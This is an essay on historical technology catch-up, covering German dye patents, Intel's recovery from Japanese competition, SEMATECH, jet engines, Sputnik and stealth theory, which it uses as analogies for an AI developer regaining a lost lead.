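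The estimate may overstate the gain from spying if the East German government sent its spies after technologies it was already investing in, since some of the gain may have come from the investment. It also cannot show what the country would have achieved by putting the same effort into its own research. Still, the evidence suggests that a few stolen secrets could be worth a lot to a capable follower close to the frontier.

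### Why complex machines are harder to copy

Stealing technology may have helped more in the past. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany responded to HMS *Dreadnought*, a new type of British battleship, by building a comparable one. A century later, the paper notes, China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to American standards, despite all the information it could collect with computers and spies.

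According to an article in War on the Rocks, a modern aircraft needs years of testing and refinement because tiny imperfections can make the whole system fail or expose it to an enemy's defences. Suppose a machine works only if every part is right, and someone copying it gets each part right 99.9% of the time. With 100 parts, the copy works about 90% of the time. With 10,000 parts, it works about once in 22,000 attempts, and getting back to 90% would require getting each part right 99.999% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because real machines tolerate some errors and engineers correct others, but small gaps in know-how can still add up in this way.

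The journal that published the article also carried a debate about it in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). One difficulty for the argument is that a rival may not need to copy the most complex machine. A missile that can shoot down an advanced fighter does much of the same job and may be far easier to make. Complexity also slows the leader, which has to find all the same errors without an example to work from. And battleships and fighters are only two of many cases, so we can't infer from them how fast imitation has become harder, or whether it has become harder for everything.

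This argument applies only partly to AI. A computer can copy a large model without error, even though the model has hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any aircraft has parts. But developers cannot learn from the copied file how to train a better model.

### German patents and German chemists

The United States has faced a similar situation before. Before the First World War, German companies supplied about three quarters of the world's synthetic dyes, according to Bedbrook's *The Rise of Chemical Industry in the United States*, and between 1900 and 1910 they received 70% of the American patents for synthetic organic compounds. The British blockade ended shipments of German dyes to the United States in 1915. The price of indigo, used for naval uniforms, rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

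American firms had money and eager customers but knew little about making dyes. To help them, the US government confiscated more than 4,500 German chemical patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and its later amendments. Between 1919 and 1926, the new Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms.

At first the patents were of little use. Du Pont, an explosives maker, entered the dye business in 1916, and its first batches of indigo came out green. In a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The Winthrop Chemical Company had the German company Bayer's patents and machinery but could not work out how to make its 63 drugs. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

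Companies therefore looked for people with experience. *Elmer Keiser Bolton* (Joyce, 1983) describes how Du Pont sent Bolton, one of its chemists, to England in December 1916 to study dye manufacture. Du Pont had just made an agreement with Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a confiscated German indigo plant and shared what it had learnt there. Even with this help, Du Pont needed several years of experiments before it could make indigo. Other American firms hired skilled employees from importers of German dyes that had lost business in the war. *Confiscated commerce* (Steen) treats this as an unusual route for technology transfer.

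Around 1920 Du Pont hired four chemists from Bayer. A student essay by Bedbrook says each was paid $25,000 a year, far more than they had earned in Germany, and credits them with finally getting the dye business moving. Prosecutors in Cologne issued warrants for their arrest. A newspaper report of the time, *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, adds that Dutch officials had seized a trunk of drawings and documents at the border. One of the four denied that he or his associates had brought any papers or formulas to America, which, if true, means Du Pont was paying for what they remembered.

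### How long the licences took to work

Moser and Voena measured how the licences affected American invention. They sorted 128,953 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow categories, and found that American firms had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of them. They then compared the rise in American patenting after 1918 in those 336 categories with the rise in the rest. Tariffs and better chemistry teaching would have helped both groups, so a larger rise in the licensed categories would suggest that the licences caused the difference.

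American inventors received an average of 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed category than they would have without the licences. The average category had 0.62 patents a year after the war, so the rise was about 24%. Across different versions of the test, Moser and Voena estimated the rise at about 20%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, saw no such increase. Firms chose which patents to license, but when Moser and Voena allowed for this, the estimated effect, if anything, increased.

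The effect took years to appear. It first became statistically clear in patents granted in 1927. It reached full strength in those granted from 1931, when the gain exceeded 40%, and lasted through the 1930s. The patent office took two or three years to grant a patent, so the largest increase in applications began around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after firms had obtained most of the licences.

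Moser and Voena think that firms learned mainly by making the German products themselves. A licence's effect on Du Pont's patents was about four times as large when Du Pont held it as when another firm did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, because Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it was already doing. But the result is consistent with the stories of green indigo and idle machines.

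By 1936 American indigo cost 16 cents a pound, slightly less than German indigo had in 1913. American firms took about twenty years to catch up in this product, with the help of foreign patents, foreign experts and tariffs. Du Pont spent $43 million before the business made a profit. The record does not show how long American firms would have needed without the Germans.

Bolton thought that training mattered more than trade secrets. In a 1920 memorandum, he wrote that German universities had helped their dye industry most by supplying chemists who knew the right way to attack a problem. He had spent two years in a leading Berlin laboratory before joining Du Pont, and had come home convinced that synthetic rubber was possible, although the German chemist working on it never made a practical one. In 1931 his researchers announced neoprene, the first commercial synthetic rubber, which they had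 developed from an American professor's work on acetylene. The ambition and way of working that Bolton brought back from Germany were enough to make something the Germans had not.

A delay of six to nine years would be hopeless for a frontier AI developer, but the comparison is too pessimistic. American dye makers started with almost no trained staff, and the licensed categories were the ones where American inventors had been weakest. American AI developers would start only a few months behind, with thousands of people who already do the work. The example of the Bayer chemists, a few people who knew what the leader did differently, is probably a closer match.

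### Paying for know-how: Ford's batteries and a Russian engine

Ford has made much the same bargain as Du Pont, but with the consent of the technology's owner. In 2023 it announced a factory in Marshall, Michigan, for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheap type in which Chinese makers lead. Ford owns the factory, and China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker, licenses the technology to Ford and provides technical help. A Ford executive has estimated that catching up alone would have taken about a decade.

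Ford has an interest in that estimate because it justifies a deal that needs political support. Even if the estimate is right about Ford, another American company with more battery experience might have been faster. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that access is not strictly necessary, but that a carmaker that must sell cheap electric cars this decade needs it in practice.

Opponents in Congress object that the licence leaves an American carmaker dependent on a Chinese supplier, and that public subsidies would benefit CATL. Virginia's governor rejected the project before Ford chose Michigan, and a 2025 tax law tightened the conditions for subsidising factories with Chinese links. Ford cut the planned capacity by about 40% in late 2023 and aimed to begin production in 2026. A working factory would show that Ford can make today's battery, but not that it could design the next one,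 since CATL's research stays in China. How much Ford's engineers learn will depend on how much they do beyond running the equipment, as American chipmakers found when they studied their Japanese rivals.

The United States also once bought the right to make a foreign rocket engine but never made it. In the 1990s the American aerospace company Lockheed Martin chose the Russian RD-180 engine for its Atlas rockets. The engine is unusually efficient because hot, oxygen-rich gas drives its pumps. Such gas damages ordinary metals, and Soviet engineers had developed alloys and coatings to withstand it. The deal included rights to produce the engine in the United States, and the American government originally wanted it built there in case the supply from Russia was cut off. But finished engines from Russia were cheap and reliable, and American companies bought them for about two decades instead of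 producing the engine themselves.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted the use of the Russian RD-180 engine for military launches. The rocket's operator then switched to a new American engine instead of making the RD-180 in the United States. This shows that a country can hold a licence and drawings for years without having a working production line. It does not prove that American engineers were incapable of building the RD-180, because nobody paid them to finish the job. A country gets the know-how only by doing the work, and cheap access to a foreign product removes much of the reason to do it.

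### Which parts of AI development are like a factory?

Some of the knowledge behind a frontier AI model can be passed on in writing, like published science. A new method for training models more efficiently may fit into a few equations and a page of code, and a competent team can test it on a small model within days. Code is also a more complete description than a dye patent, because it records every setting exactly and runs the same way on the same kind of computer anywhere. A leader that published all its code and data would therefore hold back much less than BASF did.

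Some parts of AI development seem to depend on practical experience, as running a chemical plant does. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and choosing the training data and practice tasks involves many small judgements. Developers learn to make some of these judgements from failed runs that they don't publish. A follower can rediscover these lessons, but each failed run uses computing time. Distillation lets a follower skip some of this work.

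Differences in hardware could make production know-how more important. IBM's microcode was useless on Soviet chips because IBM had tuned it to its own components. If a leading Chinese developer wrote its training software for Chinese chips, American engineers would have to rework the most closely tuned parts for American ones. The general method would still work, as IBM's operating system did on Soviet machines, but the Soviet experience suggests that adapting the rest can take longer than expected.

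Practical know-how, like that used in a factory, moves with people, and AI researchers move unevenly between countries. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. China can therefore build a strong AI team mainly from people who trained at home, few of whom have the personal ties that would make a move to California easy.

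Many Chinese researchers who went to the United States have stayed there. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American universities or companies. The United States led in AI during those years, and researchers may have come or stayed partly because the best work was there. If China took the lead, fewer might come and more might go home.

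The researchers who stayed would still greatly help an American follower. They can read Chinese papers and discussions that their colleagues cannot, and many know people in the field in China. They resemble Bolton, who had trained in Berlin before the war and knew how German chemists worked. But Bolton had left Germany by 1915, and five years later his company still needed the four men from Bayer, who knew how to make the dyes.

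## How American chipmakers regained the lead from Japan

The closest precedent for regaining a lost lead in AI is the semiconductor industry, where American firms led, fell behind and then led again. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947, and American firms dominated the industry for three decades. In the 1970s they had about twice Japan's share of the world market, according to *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999).

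Japanese firms broke that dominance with memory chips, mainly DRAMs, which hold the data a computer is working on. A new generation with four times the capacity came out roughly every three years, and the American share shrank each time.

| DRAM capacity (bits) | Peak American share | Peak Japanese share |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 83% | 17% |
| 16K (from 1976) | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 29% | 71% |
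| 256K (from 1982) | 8% | 92% |
| 1M (from 1985) | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 2% | 98% |

These figures leave out IBM and AT&T, which made many memory chips for their own use, so the country never lost the know-how. But the firms that sold chips to others were nearly wiped out. A recession delayed their expansion for the 16K chip, and the three leading American makers then had production problems. For the 64K chip they tried radical new designs, while Japanese firms chose a conservative one that their existing processes could make. Japanese chip plants also belonged to large electronics groups that could pay for new capacity during a slump. American firms cut investment during slumps, so they ran short of chips when demand recovered.

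Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales in the mid-1980s. In 1985, the American industry lost a billion dollars and 54,000 jobs, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019). Craig Barrett, who later ran Intel, recalls in STVP's *Copy Exactly Establishing Competitive Manufacturing Capabilities* (2024) that academics were telling Intel to stop making chips and only design them. As late as 1989, a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the American industry "too fragmented" to compete, as Langlois and Steinmueller report in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*.

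By then the recovery had already begun. The United States became the largest chip supplier again in 1993, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel retakes lead after sliding*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, which summarises a 1998 study by Macher, Mowery and Hodges, puts the American share above 50% in 1997.

### The gap in the factories

A chip plant prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the yield is the share of copies that work. Government figures cited by Langlois and Steinmueller put the average American yield at 60% in 1986, against 75% in Japan. By 1991 the American yield had risen to 84% and the Japanese yield to 93%. If a wafer cost the same to process in both countries, a working American chip cost 25% more to make than a Japanese one in 1986 and 11% more in 1991.

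American plants narrowed the cost gap with Japan more than they narrowed the time lag. If Japanese yields rose steadily between 1986 and 1991, they passed 84% in the middle of 1988, about two and a half years before American plants reached that level in 1991. American firms led the world market again by 1993, so it is very unlikely that they regained the lead by being better than the Japanese at manufacturing.

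Japanese plants in the 1980s led in more than yield, according to figures that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore gave in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003). They got 98% of their wafers to the end of the production line, compared with 80 to 90% at American plants. Each Japanese production worker turned out about twice as much as an American one. Even when both countries used the same equipment, the Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time, so American firms could not have closed the gap just by buying the right machines.

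Japanese chips were probably between a tenth and half as likely to be defective as American ones, and customers noticed. Moore said customers had never asked for better quality, apparently because they didn't know it was possible until Japanese firms sold it to them.

### A market that moved towards American strengths

Langlois and Steinmueller argue that most of the recovery came from skills American firms already had, and that luck mattered at least as much as strategy. American firms were good at designing complicated chips, especially microprocessors, which carry out a computer's instructions. As personal computers spread, demand for those chips grew much faster than demand for memory chips.

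A shift in demand can change a country's market share even if no factory improves. Suppose American firms make 70% of the world's processors and 10% of its memory chips. If customers spend equal amounts on the two, the American share of the total is 40%. If processors grow to two thirds of spending, the American share rises to 50%.

The real figures fit this account. In 1996 American companies made 72% of the world's microprocessors and related chips, and Japanese companies made 21%. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of chips sold on the open market that went into computers rose from 40% to 50%, while the share that went into cars and consumer electronics, where Japan was strong, fell from 28% to 23%. Intel alone made 43% of the world's microprocessors and related chips. Its 1998 revenue of $22.7 billion was larger than that of the next three chipmakers combined.

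Giving up DRAM memory chips turned out to be less dangerous than most American firms had feared, because they caught up well enough in CMOS by practising on processors and more specialised memory chips. CMOS is a low-power way of building chips that Japanese firms had mastered by making calculators, and the American firms had believed that they needed to make DRAMs to keep improving it.

The fragmentation that the MIT commission disliked also became useful. Chip design began to separate from manufacturing, and small American firms could hire contract factories, mostly in East Asia, to make their chips. These firms could succeed without learning how Japanese plants worked, though they depended on access to foreign production. More new chip firms were founded in the mid-1980s than in any earlier period, even though those were the worst years for the big producers. Most of the new firms specialised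 in custom chips that took a lot of design work.

But demand cannot explain the whole recovery. American firms also held their share of custom chips, where they competed almost directly with Japanese firms, and they could hardly have done that without better factories. The 1998 study summarised in The Wilson Quarterly credits improvements in manufacturing and product quality as well as the change in products.

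### The 386, the trade agreement and the yen

Intel's share of the profits from processors depended on its decision not to license the 386, which came out in October 1985. Chipmakers usually let at least one other company make their designs, because customers wanted a second supplier in case the first failed. Intel had licensed its earlier processors widely, and by 1985 the Japanese company NEC was using its licence to undercut Intel. Buyers were sceptical of relying on a single supplier for the 386, but early customers such as Compaq were small and needed the chip.

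Intel's decision to be the sole supplier gave it control over prices, but the decision would have failed if Intel's plants had been unreliable, because its customers had no other supplier. The decision therefore raised the reward for fixing the factories, so it was not really a separate cause from their revival.

Meanwhile, Intel was running out of money. Starting in late 1984, Japanese firms cut the price of EPROMs by 90% in nine months. These memory chips, which keep their contents when the power is off, were Intel's most profitable products. One of Hitachi's American sales offices told salesmen in a flyer to quote 10% below Intel and keep doing so until they won. Intel's sales fell by 22% in two years, and it lost $200 million in 1986.

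Intel and several other firms accused their Japanese competitors of selling EPROM memory chips below cost. In July 1986, when the American government was about to impose duties, Japan signed a trade agreement that set minimum prices and opened 20% of the Japanese market to American chips. The yen had also risen since 1985 under American pressure, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad.

The agreement stopped the price war while Intel still had enough money to rebuild its plants, which is the main reason Lécuyer thinks it mattered. It didn't win back the memory market for American firms, which sold only 2% of the newest DRAMs in 1990. Intel's EPROM business survived but barely made a profit. The agreement also made memory more expensive for American computer makers.

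### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). Its members contributed about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department matched that amount. The Reagan administration had at first opposed the idea as inappropriate industrial policy, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology, but Congress feared losing the industry to Japan. Federal support eventually totaled about $850 million.

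The consortium began with the wrong plan. Its immediate goal, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), was to show that it could make two kinds of memory chip with high yields at factory scale. SEMATECH built production lines but found that it could learn little about manufacturing without running them at full volume. Some members also expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on production.

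Around 1990 Sematech, the American chipmakers' research consortium, turned to helping American companies that made chipmaking equipment. In 1991 it spent $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with them, compared with less than $30 million two years earlier. The three members that had left by 1993 complained about this change. But the United States regained the lead in equipment too, after losing it briefly in the late 1980s.

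SEMATECH's members were mostly satisfied. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency. In a 1991 survey by the GAO, Congress's audit office, all the executives interviewed said their companies had received useful know-how. They especially valued the programme that sent their staff to work at SEMATECH for about two years.

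Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to measure the consortium's effect more objectively. They compared the research spending of members with that of other American chip firms before and after 1988, adjusting for each firm's usual spending and for good and bad years. Members' spending should have risen if the consortium persuaded them to pay for research that helped the whole industry, and fallen if it spared them from duplicating each other's research. They found that members' spending fell by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year.

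If so, SEMATECH saved its members money, and they should have been willing to fund it without a subsidy. But the estimate is uncertain. The sample included only six of the 14 members and left out giants such as IBM and AT&T. The economist Kenneth Flamm told the National Research Council that the study had problems in its data and method, and that a modified version found a difference of about zero. He also pointed out that research spending can't settle whether the consortium was worthwhile, because less duplication would be a benefit even if spending fell.

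Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether SEMATECH had any effect on productivity, because the figures for individual firms varied too much. SEMATECH came too late to start the turnaround, since the industry's profits had begun to recover in 1988, before the consortium had achieved much. It probably helped the equipment makers and gave chipmakers a legal way to share information.

### Korean competition and Japan's slump

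Japan's loss of market share to other countries also helped the United States regain first place. Korean firms took share from Japan by investing heavily in memory chips, as Japanese firms had earlier done to the United States. In 1995 the three largest Korean producers sold about 32% of the world's DRAMs, according to figures in Langlois and Steinmueller, and Samsung was the largest producer. The two American firms among the top ten sold about 14%.

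Bad timing made things worse for Japan. According to VLSI Research (2012), its chipmakers expanded in 1991 with plants for six-inch wafers, counting on a new consumer product to create demand. But the most likely candidate, high-definition television, cost more than $40,000 a set. The Japanese firms then could not build plants for eight-inch wafers in 1993. Korean firms had waited for the larger wafers, which have nearly 1.8 times the area of six-inch ones.

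Japan's recession after 1990 also weakened its chipmakers' home market. These troubles help explain why the United States retook the lead as early as 1993. They don't explain why American firms had better products, and Intel's factories had improved greatly before the recession began.

### What Intel learned in Japan

American firms learnt from Japan, and Lécuyer has reconstructed how Intel did so. Intel first heard from customers that it was behind. In 1978 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Gordon Moore, visited buyers in Japan and learnt that Japanese chips had far fewer defects. In 1980 IBM, which both bought and made chips, told Moore that Intel's yields were far below IBM's. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese plants were better still. Eugene Flath, who ran Intel's chip production, recalled that "nobody believed him, including me."

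Intel began copying Japanese methods in 1981, including total quality management, which gives workers more responsibility for finding problems early. By mid-1984 it had doubled its yields to about 50%. But its machines still ran only about a fifth of the time, as they had in the 1970s.

Intel's engineers got a closer look at Japanese manufacturing almost by accident. In 1983 Intel was short of capacity and decided to have its older chips made in Japan. Oki and Sanyo, two second-tier firms that wanted the business, opened their plants to Intel's engineers, who found yields of around 90%. During the crisis of 1985 and 1986, engineers and managers returned for long stays and studied the production lines, equipment and daily procedures. Intel derived much of its production technology from these visits.

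Intel also made technology-sharing agreements with Fujitsu, Mitsubishi and Matsushita, and sent people to Japanese universities, especially Tohoku University. It bought Japanese machines and materials, and its small intelligence unit combed the Japanese press.

Three practices changed most in Intel's plants:

- **Cleanliness.** Intel's engineers used to look for a defect, prove that it lowered the yield, and only then remove its source. Japanese plants simply cleaned everything, including the chemicals and gas lines, and Intel rebuilt its clean rooms to do the same.
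- **Maintenance.** Intel had repaired its own machines. It now asked the makers to station staff in its plants, and paid them more when the machines ran longer.
- **Automation.** Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines to move wafers around, a job that workers had done by hand.

These ideas, such as "clean everything," are easy to write down, and Intel's Tokyo office had been sending warnings for years. The visits seem to have supplied the details and the conviction that such results were possible and worth the cost.

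But Intel developed its most distinctive method itself. Its engineers used to develop new processes on the production lines, where they competed with production staff for machines. From the late 1980s they developed each process in a separate pilot plant until yields were high. Under a policy called "copy exactly", Intel then built each factory as a copy of the pilot plant, down to the length of the pipes, and no factory could change anything without a central committee's approval. New plants matched the pilot plant's yield almost at once, which had previously taken two years. Japanese firms did not do this; each of their plants had its own processes.

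Between 1984 and the early 1990s, the share of time that Intel's machines were in use rose from 20% to 60%. Yields passed 80% in 1992. No one can say how much of this improvement came from Japan. Barrett, who took over manufacturing in 1985, also dismissed nearly 5,000 workers and closed eight factories, starting with the oldest and least productive. Closing those factories would have raised Intel's averages even if the others had not improved.

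### Was access to Japan necessary?

Lécuyer considers better manufacturing necessary for Intel's comeback, while Langlois and Steinmueller say that imitating Japan was the smaller part of the American recovery. These views conflict less than they seem to. Intel, though very important, was one company, and it needed reliable factories because it had made itself the only supplier of its processors. Many other American firms grew by designing chips that other companies manufactured.

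Even if Intel had to improve its factories, it may not have needed to learn how from Japan. IBM had much better yields in 1980, and in the 1970s Texas Instruments and Motorola sometimes had twice the yields of Silicon Valley firms. IBM and Texas Instruments had also automated. Without access to Japan, Intel might have hired their engineers or worked out more for itself, as it did with "copy exactly".

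Learning from Japan seems to have helped the American industry as a whole recover faster and more broadly, but American firms regained first place while their plants were still behind Japan's. The case therefore does not support the claim that foreign access was strictly necessary.

In practice, Intel may have needed access to Japanese companies. It was losing money quickly and had perhaps a few years to fix its factories when Oki and Sanyo showed it a complete working example. Without them, Intel might have reached the same yields several years later, after its customers had left or its money had run out. Nobody can check this, because Intel did have their help. The trade agreement and the boom in personal computers also gave Intel more time than it could have counted on.

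Flamm notes that a joint research project run by Japan's government and chipmakers in the late 1970s helped shape the concept of SEMATECH. An embargo would not have kept that idea out, because Americans only had to know that the Japanese project existed and had apparently worked.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Japan was an ally that relied on the United States for its defence, so Washington could press it to let the yen rise and to accept a trade agreement. Japanese firms could also invite American engineers into their plants without seeming disloyal. Anyone could buy Japanese chips, test them and take them apart, and Intel could buy the machines that made them. A country that was behind in AI might have none of these advantages if the leader were a rival that restricted access to its models and the movement of its engineers.

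Intel learned a great deal from Oki and Sanyo, even though neither firm led the Japanese industry. Similarly, in a country with dozens of capable AI developers, a second-tier developer might be willing to trade knowledge that the best one would not share.

American chipmakers had also lost less than an AI follower would have. They were behind in manufacturing and memory chips but were still excellent designers, and they recovered partly by moving to products where design mattered more. They never regained the lead in DRAMs. The frontier AI lead depends on general ability, so a developer that was behind could do well in a specialised market without regaining the lead. To regain it, the developer would need something more like the change in CMOS, where American firms had to catch up in the technology itself.

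The recovery was also slow by the standards of AI. The United States took about eight years to regain first place from Japan, and Lécuyer counts nearly fifteen from Intel's first worries about quality to the end of its reforms. A country trying to catch up in AI should be able to learn faster, because AI models take months to train while chip plants take years to build. But if the leader were improving as fast as today's developers, even a quarter of the time the chipmakers took could be too long.

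### Losing the leading edge again

The United States later lost its strength in manufacturing. In the late 2010s Intel's new production process ran years late, and Intel was overtaken by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC had grown by serving American firms, such as Nvidia, that designed chips but had no factories. This split between design and production had helped the American recovery, but it left the country dependent on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips.

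This time the leading chipmaker, TSMC, came to the United States. It announced a plant in Arizona in 2020, trained American recruits in Taiwan, and sent experienced Taiwanese workers to Arizona when construction fell behind. The plant began volume production at the end of 2024 with what TSMC calls its 4-nanometre process (a smaller number means a newer generation). At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to equip a second Arizona plant that year and start 3-nanometre production there in the second half of 2027. Its factories in Taiwan were already making 2-nanometre chips, and most of its research remained in Taiwan. Intel had also started making chips in Arizona with its own advanced process.

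## Jet engines, rockets, stealth aircraft and supercomputers: American catch-up with and without foreign help

American chipmakers could study Japanese factories, so their recovery does not show how the United States would have done without foreign help. Four other cases cover a wider range of access to foreign work. Britain gave the United States a complete jet engine in 1941, while the Soviet Union revealed almost nothing about its rockets after Sputnik. The designers of stealth aircraft used a published Soviet theory, and IBM regained the record for the fastest computer with a design that drew little on Japanese work.

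### A jet engine from Britain

In April 1941 Henry Arnold, the general in charge of the US Army's air forces, saw Britain's first jet aircraft at an English airfield. He later recalled this as the most important information of the trip, according to HistoryNet. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had designed the aircraft's engine. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the hot exhaust, which also spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The aircraft first flew that May, when the United States had no jet engine.

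Britain was at war and shared its jet engine technology with the United States. General Electric received one of Whittle's engines, flown from Scotland in a bomber's bomb bay, and drawings of an improved version, according to GE Aerospace. Engineers from Whittle's company came to help, and Whittle followed in 1942.

The company was also well prepared. The government chose it because it made turbosuperchargers, which use a piston engine's exhaust to spin a turbine that pumps more air into the engine. Its engineers already knew how to build turbines that survive high speeds and hot gas. A small team in Massachusetts reproduced and improved Whittle's design in secret, according to GE Aerospace's *The turbojet engine that launched the U.S., GE into the jet age* (2017). The first American jet, the Bell XP-59A, flew on 1 October 1942, a year after the engine left Britain and 17 months after the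 first British flight. Air Force Magazine's *It's Only a Prop* (1995) says the Americans copied the design because there was no time for original research.

The P-59 was a disappointment. It reached 404 miles per hour, 20 to 30 miles per hour slower than later American piston fighters, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Bell P-59 Airacomet*. Lockheed built a much better jet, which first flew in January 1944, but its prototype used another British engine. American jets saw no combat before the war ended, so if that was the deadline, the United States missed it even with full access.

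Britain's help with jet engines seems to have saved the United States a year or two rather than a decade. Westinghouse, which had lost out to General Electric for the Whittle work, ran a jet engine of its own design in March 1943, about eleven months after General Electric first ran its copy of the British engine. Westinghouse did know by then that jets could fly, which must have made it easier to commit money to one.

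### After Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched its first, Explorer I, 119 days later, on 31 January 1958. This delay understates the Soviet lead, because Soviet rockets could lift far heavier loads. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and Explorer weighed 14. The Soviet Union put a person into orbit in April 1961, ten months before the United States did. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, nearly twelve years after Sputnik, and by then the United States was clearly ahead.

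American engineers caught up without Soviet designs, but they had received foreign help earlier. In 1945 the US Army sent Wernher von Braun and other captured German engineers to New Mexico to test German V-2 rockets (Westwick, *Hayalet Uçaklar Teknik Evrim*, 2024, the Turkish edition of a history of stealth aircraft). Von Braun's team later built the rocket that launched Explorer I. The Soviet Union had also taken German engineers and V-2 parts, so both countries started from German rocket technology. By 1957 the Americans had been working with that knowledge for twelve years, and a Soviet embargo could not have removed it.

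The 119-day gap also resulted more from a choice than from a lack of knowledge. Von Braun's team had flown a similar rocket in September 1956, and with a live final stage it might have put a satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik. But the government had given the satellite project to the Navy, and did not tell von Braun's team to prepare a launch until November 1957, after the Soviet Union had put up a second satellite. The Navy's rocket exploded on the launch pad the following month.

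Catching up in heavy rockets took much more domestic effort. In 1958 the government founded NASA and ARPA, an agency for long-range military research that at first coordinated the country's missile projects. At its peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. A country with less money, or without von Braun's team, would probably have needed much longer.

### Translating Soviet science

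Sputnik also caused a public outcry over how few Americans could read Soviet research. In 1947 only 17 American high schools taught Russian, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017). But the government had been working on the problem for a decade. *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, by Bagnall of the CIA, traces the government's programme of summarising Soviet articles back to August 1947. The number of Soviet scientific journals available rose from 87 in 1952 to 328 by 1956. In 1955 the American Institute of Physics began publishing a Soviet physics journal in English with government money, and Physics Today's *Russian Translation Program* (1956) announced three more. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, opened in March 1957, about six months before Sputnik, according to Readex's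 *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS)*.

After Sputnik the translation effort grew, but the number of readers stayed small. Ruggles's *Translations of Soviet Publications* counted about 75 Soviet scientific and technical journals in English translation by June 1959. Each had 200 to 300 subscribers on average, and none had as many as 1,000. A subscription cost about a tenth as much as the translation, so price alone does not explain the low demand.

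The best figures on the use of Soviet research come from a survey described by Ruggles, in which Saul Herner interviewed 500 medical scientists at 59 research organisations in 1956 and 1957. Nearly half had looked for or obtained Soviet information in the previous six months, but only 58 followed Soviet journals regularly, and only eight of those read them in translation. Most relied on short summaries or second-hand reports in English. The survey took place before most of the translated journals began and covered only medicine, so rocket engineers may have behaved differently.

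The delays and the quality of the papers also put readers off. In a 1962 test, referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles as if they were direct submissions. They would have accepted 76% of the cancer papers, 31% of the physiology papers and 23% of the biophysics papers, according to *Regarding a Possible Excess of Translation*, a chapter of a 1966 National Academies report. The chapter argued that translating whole journals delayed the few important papers. Most American chemists in a separate survey preferred summaries, reviews and translations of single articles on request.

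Translating everything would have been expensive. Bagnall estimated Soviet scientific output at 1.5 million pages a year and the cost of translating it at a little over $6 million, about $4 a page. Ruggles estimated $25 a page, including every step from airmail to delivery to the subscriber, and calculated that $25 million a year could instead teach at least 75,000 Americans to read Russian. Computers could not yet do the work. A program that IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated in 1954 had a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six rules of grammar, and government funding for machine translation collapsed after the 1966 report.

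Americans could not have learned how to build a Soviet rocket from even perfect translations. Bagnall writes that the early Soviet literature had a surprising amount about current research but virtually nothing about how to apply it. Soon after Sputnik, the CIA was still investigating whether it could learn about the Soviet missile industry by combining fragments from unrelated articles. The translations may have helped American scientists in other ways, but there is little sign that they closed the gap in rockets.

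The programme was still useful. A few important papers can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, as the study of scientists in the First World War found. The 1966 report criticised the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division for giving translations away, because this encouraged people to order translations they did not use. Five years later, the division translated a Soviet book that helped American engineers design aircraft that Soviet radar could hardly detect.

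### The Soviet theory behind stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft differ from the other cases because no other country had them. The United States was behind in another sense, because by the early 1970s Soviet-made air defences could shoot down American-made aircraft in large numbers, as they did in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. According to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the Defense Department began a programme in 1974 to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft to a tenth.

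That goal was harder than it looks. An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar waves back to their source. The distance R at which a radar can detect it is proportional to the fourth root of σ, because the waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

To cut the distance at which radar could detect an aircraft to a tenth, engineers had to cut its radar cross-section to a ten-thousandth. The aircraft's shape mattered more than any radar-absorbing coating, so they needed a way to calculate how a given shape would reflect radar waves.

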